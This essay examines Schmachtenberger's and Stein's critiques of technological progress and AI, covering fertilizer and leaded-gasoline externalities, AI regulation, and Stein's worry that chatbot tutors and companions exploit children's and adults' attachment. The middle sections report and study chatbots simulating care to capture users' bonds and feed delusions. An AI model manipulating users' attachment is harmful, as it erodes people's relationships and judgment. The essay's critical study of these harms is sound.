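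The project calls progress immature when people judge a change by a narrow goal and ignore the harm it does elsewhere. It says real progress has to "systematically identify and internalize its externalities as far as reasonably possible". Internalizing an externality means making whoever causes the harm prevent it or pay for it. Schmachtenberger explained the idea by distinguishing advancement from betterment. A new iPhone is more advanced than the last one because it can do more, but its technical specifications don't determine whether it makes the world better, which is a moral question.

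The paper's main case study is the Haber-Bosch process, which takes nitrogen from the air to make ammonia for fertilizer. Fritz Haber achieved the reaction in 1909, and Carl Bosch made it work on an industrial scale by 1913. Plants need nitrogen, and farmed soil runs short of it, so cheap fertilizer greatly increased harvests. The project estimates that almost two-fifths of the people now alive would not exist without the process.

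The same fertilizer washes into rivers and the sea, where it feeds algae. The algae use up the oxygen in the water, creating dead zones where fish cannot live. Nitrates also enter drinking water, and the supply chain for synthetic nitrogen produces about 2 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The project then traces the effects further, through pesticides and poorer diets to the growth of cities and the clearing of the Amazon for cattle. It admits that the causal links vary in strength. But it attributes many features of modern life to fertilizer, and the reader cannot tell how much harm would remain if farmers used it more carefully.

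The project proposes regenerative agriculture as an alternative, which rebuilds the soil through methods such as composting, crop rotation and cover crops. Some of these methods work well, but the project does not show that they could feed eight billion people without synthetic fertilizer. Sri Lanka banned imports of synthetic fertilizer in April 2021 and abandoned most of the ban within seven months, but its next main rice harvest still fell sharply. The project proposes a gradual change, so a sudden ban is a poor test of it, but the ban does show how dangerous the transition could be.

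The project also proposes a way to look for side effects before a product exists. Designers would first ask whether the problem needs a technical solution, then try to remove its cause or adapt something already in use. If they still needed an invention, they would do "yellow teaming", in which a team assumes that the plan succeeds and asks what else it would change, including who would gain power, what rivals would build in response and which habits users would lose. This differs from red teaming, in which people attack a plan to find out how it could fail.

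Schmachtenberger used older customs to show that societies can restrain themselves. He said in an interview that some peoples of the Pacific Northwest had rules that when they invented better fishing hooks, they should spend less time fishing instead of catching more. He also described the Sabbath as a solution to a multipolar trap, because nobody could get ahead by working that day if the law stopped everyone. Both customs relied on rules that a community could enforce on its members, and rival countries have no such rules between them.

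### AI and the reply from defenders of progress

In the paper, the project blames the immature idea of progress for the current race to build AI. Some technologists expect a superintelligent machine to solve climate change, disease and political conflict, and conclude that people have a duty to build it quickly. The project replies that they have not explained how to keep this solution from creating worse problems, as earlier solutions did. It wants the most dangerous technologies, including AI, to require regulators' approval before release. Regulators would consider how well people understand a system and how it might combine with other technologies, and developers would have to prove that it was safe.

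Schmachtenberger made the same demand in a July 2024 episode of The Great Simplification, using leaded gasoline as a warning. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found in 1921 that adding lead stopped engines from knocking. Leaded gasoline damaged the brains of generations of children before the last country banned it for cars in 2021. Schmachtenberger said that the lead had caused the loss of a billion IQ points in the United States, though in the earlier interview he had given that figure for the whole world. The harm was enormous by either figure. But doctors knew that lead was poisonous before it was added to gasoline, so the case is better evidence for stronger rules than for the claim that new technologies have unforeseeable effects.

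Defenders of technological progress can answer that a list of harms leaves out the benefits. Fertilizer pollutes the sea, but it also keeps billions of people alive, and the project never weighs the two against each other. Caution can also do harm, as when patients die while a useful drug waits for approval. Those deaths are harder to notice than deaths from a bad drug, so delay looks safer than it is. People have also often repaired the damage with better technology, as when refiners found other ways to stop engine knock. On this view, a society should expect mistakes and become good at correcting them, because nobody can predict all the effects of an invention.

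A guest on a podcast from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business applied this reasoning to AI. The guest wished nobody had invented the cotton gin, which made slavery more profitable, but said such harms are often hard to foresee. In the guest's view, no rules written in advance could cover everything AI might do. The guest said ChatGPT may have been released too early, but there would hardly have been a debate about regulation without it. The guest also argued that institutions, like technologies, improve through trial and error.

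That is a strong argument for most uses of AI, where people can notice a mistake and fix it. It fails if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe, because people may be unable to correct it afterward. The project demands proof of safety only for technologies that could cause global disaster, so the disagreement is smaller than its attack on progress suggests. The remaining disagreement is over how to decide which AI systems are that dangerous, and how much proof to require when no test can rule out every harm.

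## Stein's focus on education and attachment, and how it differs from Schmachtenberger's

Stein's greatest worry is that children might learn so much from machines, and enjoy their company so much, that they stop turning to other people. This harm could come from an AI system doing its job well, whereas safety tests look for things a system might do wrong. He explained the worry in May 2024 on The Great Simplification, in a conversation with Nate Hagens that began with schools and reached AI only after about 80 minutes.

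### Why Stein starts with education

Stein's theory starts from a civilization's need to hand down its abilities, which he calls "intergenerational transmission". On The Great Simplification (2025), he gave the example of a country with nuclear reactors, which needs nuclear physicists but will eventually have none if its schools fail badly enough. A civilization can also fail while the knowledge survives, if young people don't want to take over the work or don't believe that the institutions deserve their effort.

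Stein came to this view by studying standardized tests. Under No Child Left Behind, a 2002 American education law, test scores had serious consequences for students, teachers and school districts, so teachers spent their time preparing students for the tests. The scores then stopped being a good measure of what the schools taught. Stein cited Campbell's law, which holds that the more weight people put on a social measure, the more they will corrupt it. Officials responded to poor results with more testing. Stein called this an "iatrogenic spiral", in which a treatment causes harm and the doctor prescribes more of it.

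His historical evidence is less direct. He suggested that Rome's bureaucracy became so complicated that its elders could no longer pass on the unwritten knowledge needed to run it, though he called this an inference. Failing education could just as easily have been a result of Rome's decline as a cause. Hagens introduced him as someone who puts education at the root of the metacrisis, but Stein himself said only that the world needs an "educational renaissance" as much as it needs economic, technological and political change. That claim is easier to defend, because education can be necessary without being the source of every other problem.

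Technology makes the task harder by changing the world faster than schools can follow. Stein said schools are now "decades behind". He doesn't want them to chase every fad, since part of their job is to preserve what older people know. But he thinks they can change quickly in an emergency, as American schools did after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

### Teacherly authority

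Stein distinguishes education from schooling. Schools are a fairly recent invention, while people have educated their children for as long as there have been people. In his basic picture of education, an older person and a younger person attend to something together, such as a fire the child wants to learn to light.

The adult in this picture has teacherly authority, the standing that makes a person worth learning from. Both adult and child know that the adult is more skilled. The child wants to learn, and the adult wants the child to catch up, so the authority is temporary. A school can put someone in charge of a class without any of this being true, and Stein thinks students who notice may become cynical about teachers in general. He doesn't blame most teachers, and credits them with making an outdated system work at all.

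Stein believes that parents should be a child's first example of this authority, and that they now compete for it with influencers and AI systems that address millions of children. This is a useful description of the change, but the change is hard to measure. Children have long learned from authors and broadcasters they never met, and a good book doesn't obviously weaken a parent's authority.

Stein's alternative would turn a whole city into a place of learning. Residents would register what they could teach and what they wanted to learn, and software would match them in temporary classes of mixed ages. Students might learn biochemistry by cleaning up a polluted pond. He adapted the idea from Ivan Illich, a critic of compulsory schooling, and proposed trying it in one city for three years, with a basic income so that adults had time to teach. The matching software would use AI but would never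 imitate a person.

He expects companies to take a different route. In his 2024 forecast, people first get an AI personal assistant, which develops into a tutor that knows the child better than any teacher does. Parents buy it because other children have it. Eventually some people argue that leaving a child without one is irresponsible, and a generation grows up socializing more with machines than with humans. Stein called the result "the death of our humanity," by which he meant that people would survive, but the young and the old might no longer recognize each other as the same kind of moral being.

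He borrowed this last step from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who feared that genetically designed children might not see their actions as their own. The comparison is strained, because a child with an AI tutor still has parents, friends and many unplanned experiences. Stein said this was "the path that we're on", but he didn't say how much time with machines would be too much.

### From attention to attachment

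By 2026 Stein had described more precisely how this might happen. Social media hold people's attention with rewards from other people, such as likes, whereas a chatbot can supply the reward itself by seeming to care about the user. Stein said in 2025 that capturing attention "displaces love", while capturing attachment "simulates love".

In developmental psychology, attachment is the psychiatrist John Bowlby's term for the bond that leads a young child to seek safety with a caregiver. Later researchers linked the quality of such bonds to relationships and mental health in adulthood. Attachment hacking is Stein's term for technology that exploits this capacity to bond. He discussed it in January 2026 on *Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis*, a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that studies the harms of digital technology.

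According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, a summary of that interview, Stein compares attention hacking to substance abuse and attachment hacking to a bad relationship. Taking the device away might help with the first, but for the second he advises relatives to stay in contact, point out the manipulation gradually and expect the person to grieve, because they are losing a relationship that felt real. He acknowledges that there is no established treatment yet.

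The press uses "AI psychosis" for cases where people lose touch with reality after long conversations with a chatbot. Stein thinks these cases distract from a larger problem, which he calls "subclinical attachment disorders". People with one would prefer intimacy with machines to intimacy with friends, partners or parents, but would have no diagnosable symptoms. He expects these milder cases to do more harm overall because there could be so many of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, if ten million people used chatbots heavily, a psychosis that struck one in 10,000 would affect 1,000 people, while a milder disorder that struck one in 20 would affect 500,000.

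Nobody knows how many people have formed bonds with chatbots. Prinstein (2025), a psychologist who supports Stein's research, told the United States Senate that more than half of young people report using chatbots at least a few times a month. That shows how many could be exposed, but someone who asks a chatbot for homework help twice a month hasn't necessarily formed a bond with it.

Stein's explanation of AI psychosis is more speculative. He thinks people read one another's minds partly through mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another act. A chatbot gives the same signals as a person but, in his view, has no inner state for the user to be right or wrong about. He hypothesizes that hours of this every day can damage a person's ability to test reality. But neuroscientists disagree about how much mirror neurons explain even in human empathy,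 and his case against humanlike chatbots would be stronger without the mirror neuron claim.

Stein answers the objection that children have always loved teddy bears by saying that a bear never tries to convince a child that it is real, and that a healthy child still prefers its mother. A therapist who commented on the Center's summary thought this missed the main difference, which is that a child with a teddy bear usually also has caring people in its life, while an AI companion may stand in for absent people. On this view, loneliness created the market for AI companions, and better product design won't cure that loneliness.

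### Case histories and a controlled trial

Stein founded the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition to study these problems. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced in February that it was joining, along with Prinstein, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, the Center for Humane Technology and the Human Change Foundation. The coalition collects anonymous accounts from adults who have noticed changes in their own behavior, mood or relationships, or those of someone they know, after prolonged AI use. It also hopes to help clinicians recognize and treat such cases.

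Stein has analyzed dozens of cases by reading the conversations and interviewing the people affected, according to the Center for Humane Technology. Transcripts are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote and how a delusion grew, but they can't show how common the problem is, because people who suffered harm have more reason to come forward. The coalition doesn't accept accounts from anyone under 18, so it will learn about children, Stein's main concern, only secondhand.

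Doctors have similar difficulty establishing cause. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You’re Not Crazy*, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became psychotic while using a chatbot. They warned that it is unclear how often chatbots bring on a new illness and how often they worsen an existing one.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI ran a controlled trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy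 use instead of the other way round.

The randomized comparisons fit Stein's theory less well. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. In *Zak Stein on K-12 Education in the AI Era*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Stein compared the companies' own research to a tobacco company's admission that its product causes cancer. This trial doesn't support so strong a comparison, because it had no group without a chatbot and average use was only about five minutes a day, far less than in the cases that worry him most.

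### Cause, loss, remedy and value

Stein met Schmachtenberger in 2015, at the conference where he first heard the word "metacrisis". They answer several basic questions differently, but neither presents his answers as corrections of the other's.

Schmachtenberger sees "narrow goal achieving" as the deepest cause. Stein said in 2024 that the core of the issue is "actually value", meaning that modern societies can no longer say with confidence what is worth pursuing, and so can't teach it. The two explanations complement each other when applied to school tests. Stein explains why people mistake a test score for an education, and Schmachtenberger explains why a school that sees the mistake may still have to compete for high scores.

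They also emphasize different losses. Schmachtenberger fears tyranny and a catastrophe in which AI is "an accelerant". Stein shares those fears but adds the loss of human relationships, which could happen while everyone remained alive and comfortable. He placed this loss at "the deepest place in the oppression attractor", the dystopia in Schmachtenberger's scheme. If he is right, the third attractor would have to protect human relationships too.

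Schmachtenberger's remedies depend on coordination because there are certain costs that "either everybody has to or nobody can" pay. Stein wants an emergency education law that would limit some technologies in schools and pay for more teachers. He also proposes an experiment in one city, which could begin without a treaty. They differ mainly in where to start, since Schmachtenberger has also called for better education. Both want to slow AI down, and when Hagens asked Stein what he would do with a magic wand, Stein said he would "immediately pause all work on AI".

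Stein's most distinctive claim is that values are objective features of reality. He defends it in *First Principles and First Values* (2024), which he wrote with Marc Gafni and Ken Wilber under the shared pen name David J. Temple. He told Hagens that he regards value as "as real as the physical fields", and that people can learn to perceive it by opening what he calls "the eye of value". The book lists 16 values, including integrity, intimacy and personhood. Part of his argument is that the universe preserves structures with integrity, which shows that it values them.

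That argument confuses lasting with being good. Smallpox lasted for thousands of years, and that didn't make it valuable. Stein argues more convincingly that a way of life that lets other people live differently is better than one that crushes them. But he credits this kind of reasoning to John Rawls and Habermas, who defended it without claiming that the universe has values.

Schmachtenberger thinks some goals are better than others, since he wants AI developers to serve "the thriving of all life in perpetuity". But this phrase leaves open whether value would exist without anyone to hold it, so it isn't evidence that he disagrees with Stein. Their practical proposals don't depend on that question, since a parent can protect a child's friendships without answering it.

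### A tutor that a child prefers to people

Suppose a ten-year-old girl has an AI math tutor that is always accurate and keeps her data private. After a year she is far ahead of her class, and she would rather spend an afternoon with the tutor than with her father or her friends.

Competition explains much of how she got there. Jim Rutt imagined an artificial Aristotle that improved children's chances of getting into Princeton, and said ambitious parents would rush to sign up. Other parents would then have to follow or see their children fall behind, which is a multipolar trap. Companies would face one too, because a tutor with a warm personality keeps customers longer, and a company that made its tutor plainer could lose them to a rival.

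Now suppose a public agency with no rivals gives every child the same tutor for free. Universities have room for everyone who qualifies, so parents have no reason to compete. The girl still prefers the tutor. Schmachtenberger could reply that the agency has pursued a narrow goal, mathematics, and treated her friendships as an externality. That description is fair, but it doesn't explain what she loses if she is happy and learning well.

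Stein told Rutt that a parent's attention means something to a child partly because it is limited and the parent could have given it to something else. He also argued that human conversation creates obligations. If he promised to bring Rutt a glass of water and didn't, Rutt could blame him, whereas a machine that failed to bring it would only have malfunctioned. On Stein's account, a girl who spends most of her time with an AI tutor gets less practice at keeping promises, forgiving people and earning their trust, however accurate the tutor is.

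Rutt wasn't sure that machines could never pay attention in the relevant sense, but the point about obligation stands either way, as long as nobody can hold the machine responsible. A more serious difficulty is that preferring something else to people isn't in itself harmful. Many children prefer books or horses to people for a time, and a good tutor might finish the day's lesson quickly and leave more time for friends.

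Stein says a technology that affects people's attachments should improve their human relationships, which suggests a way to find out. Researchers could follow children with and without such tutors for several years and compare their friendships and their willingness to confide in adults. They could also observe how the children with tutors cope when the tutor is unavailable. If the children with tutors did as well as the others, that would be strong evidence against his theory.

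### Access to good teaching

Rutt also raised the best objection to Stein's caution, which is that good teachers are scarce, but software can copy good teaching at almost no cost. Children in the worst schools might gain the most. A host at the Center for Humane Technology, which shares many of Stein's worries, said he too wanted to believe in an "infinitely patient tutor".

Some evidence supports the objection. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), De Simone and colleagues tested a six-week program in Nigeria in which secondary students practiced English with Microsoft Copilot. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to a control group, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. But teachers guided the sessions, so the study doesn't show that children would do as well with a machine alone.

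Stein does not deny that AI can teach. He is dyslexic, and he told Rutt that an electronic spell checker had made him a better writer as a child. He is concerned with whether a tool builds a skill or replaces it. He compares tools that replace skills to a mechanical exoskeleton, which lets people lift heavier weights while their muscles waste away.

An experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey supports the comparison. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues found that students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students who never had one. On a later exam, which both groups took without a chatbot, they did 17 percent worse. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely prevented the drop in exam scores.

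Stein accepts AI tutors under similar conditions. A mathematics tutor should teach only mathematics and give no life advice. It should be less interesting than a person, and it should notify a teacher when a child has done well so the teacher can praise the child. He also wants age limits on systems that imitate people. In March 2026, on the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Hacks Your Brain's Attachment System*, he discussed "cognitive security tools" meant to keep AI from undermining people's relationships and judgment.

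Wang and colleagues tested something close to this in *Tutor CoPilot* (2024). Their system suggested questions and explanations to 900 human tutors, who worked with 1,800 students. Students whose tutors had the system were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of the lowest-rated tutors.

That design still needs a human tutor, and many children don't have one. When Rutt asked whether a good machine might be better than a bad parent or teacher, Stein replied that technology companies were selling a cure for problems they had helped to cause. That reply is somewhat persuasive when the problem is parents distracted by their phones, but much less so when a child's village has never had a physics teacher. A plain machine tutor that teaches only physics would meet most of Stein's conditions, and refusing it would not protect the child's relationship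 with a physics teacher, because the child doesn't have one.
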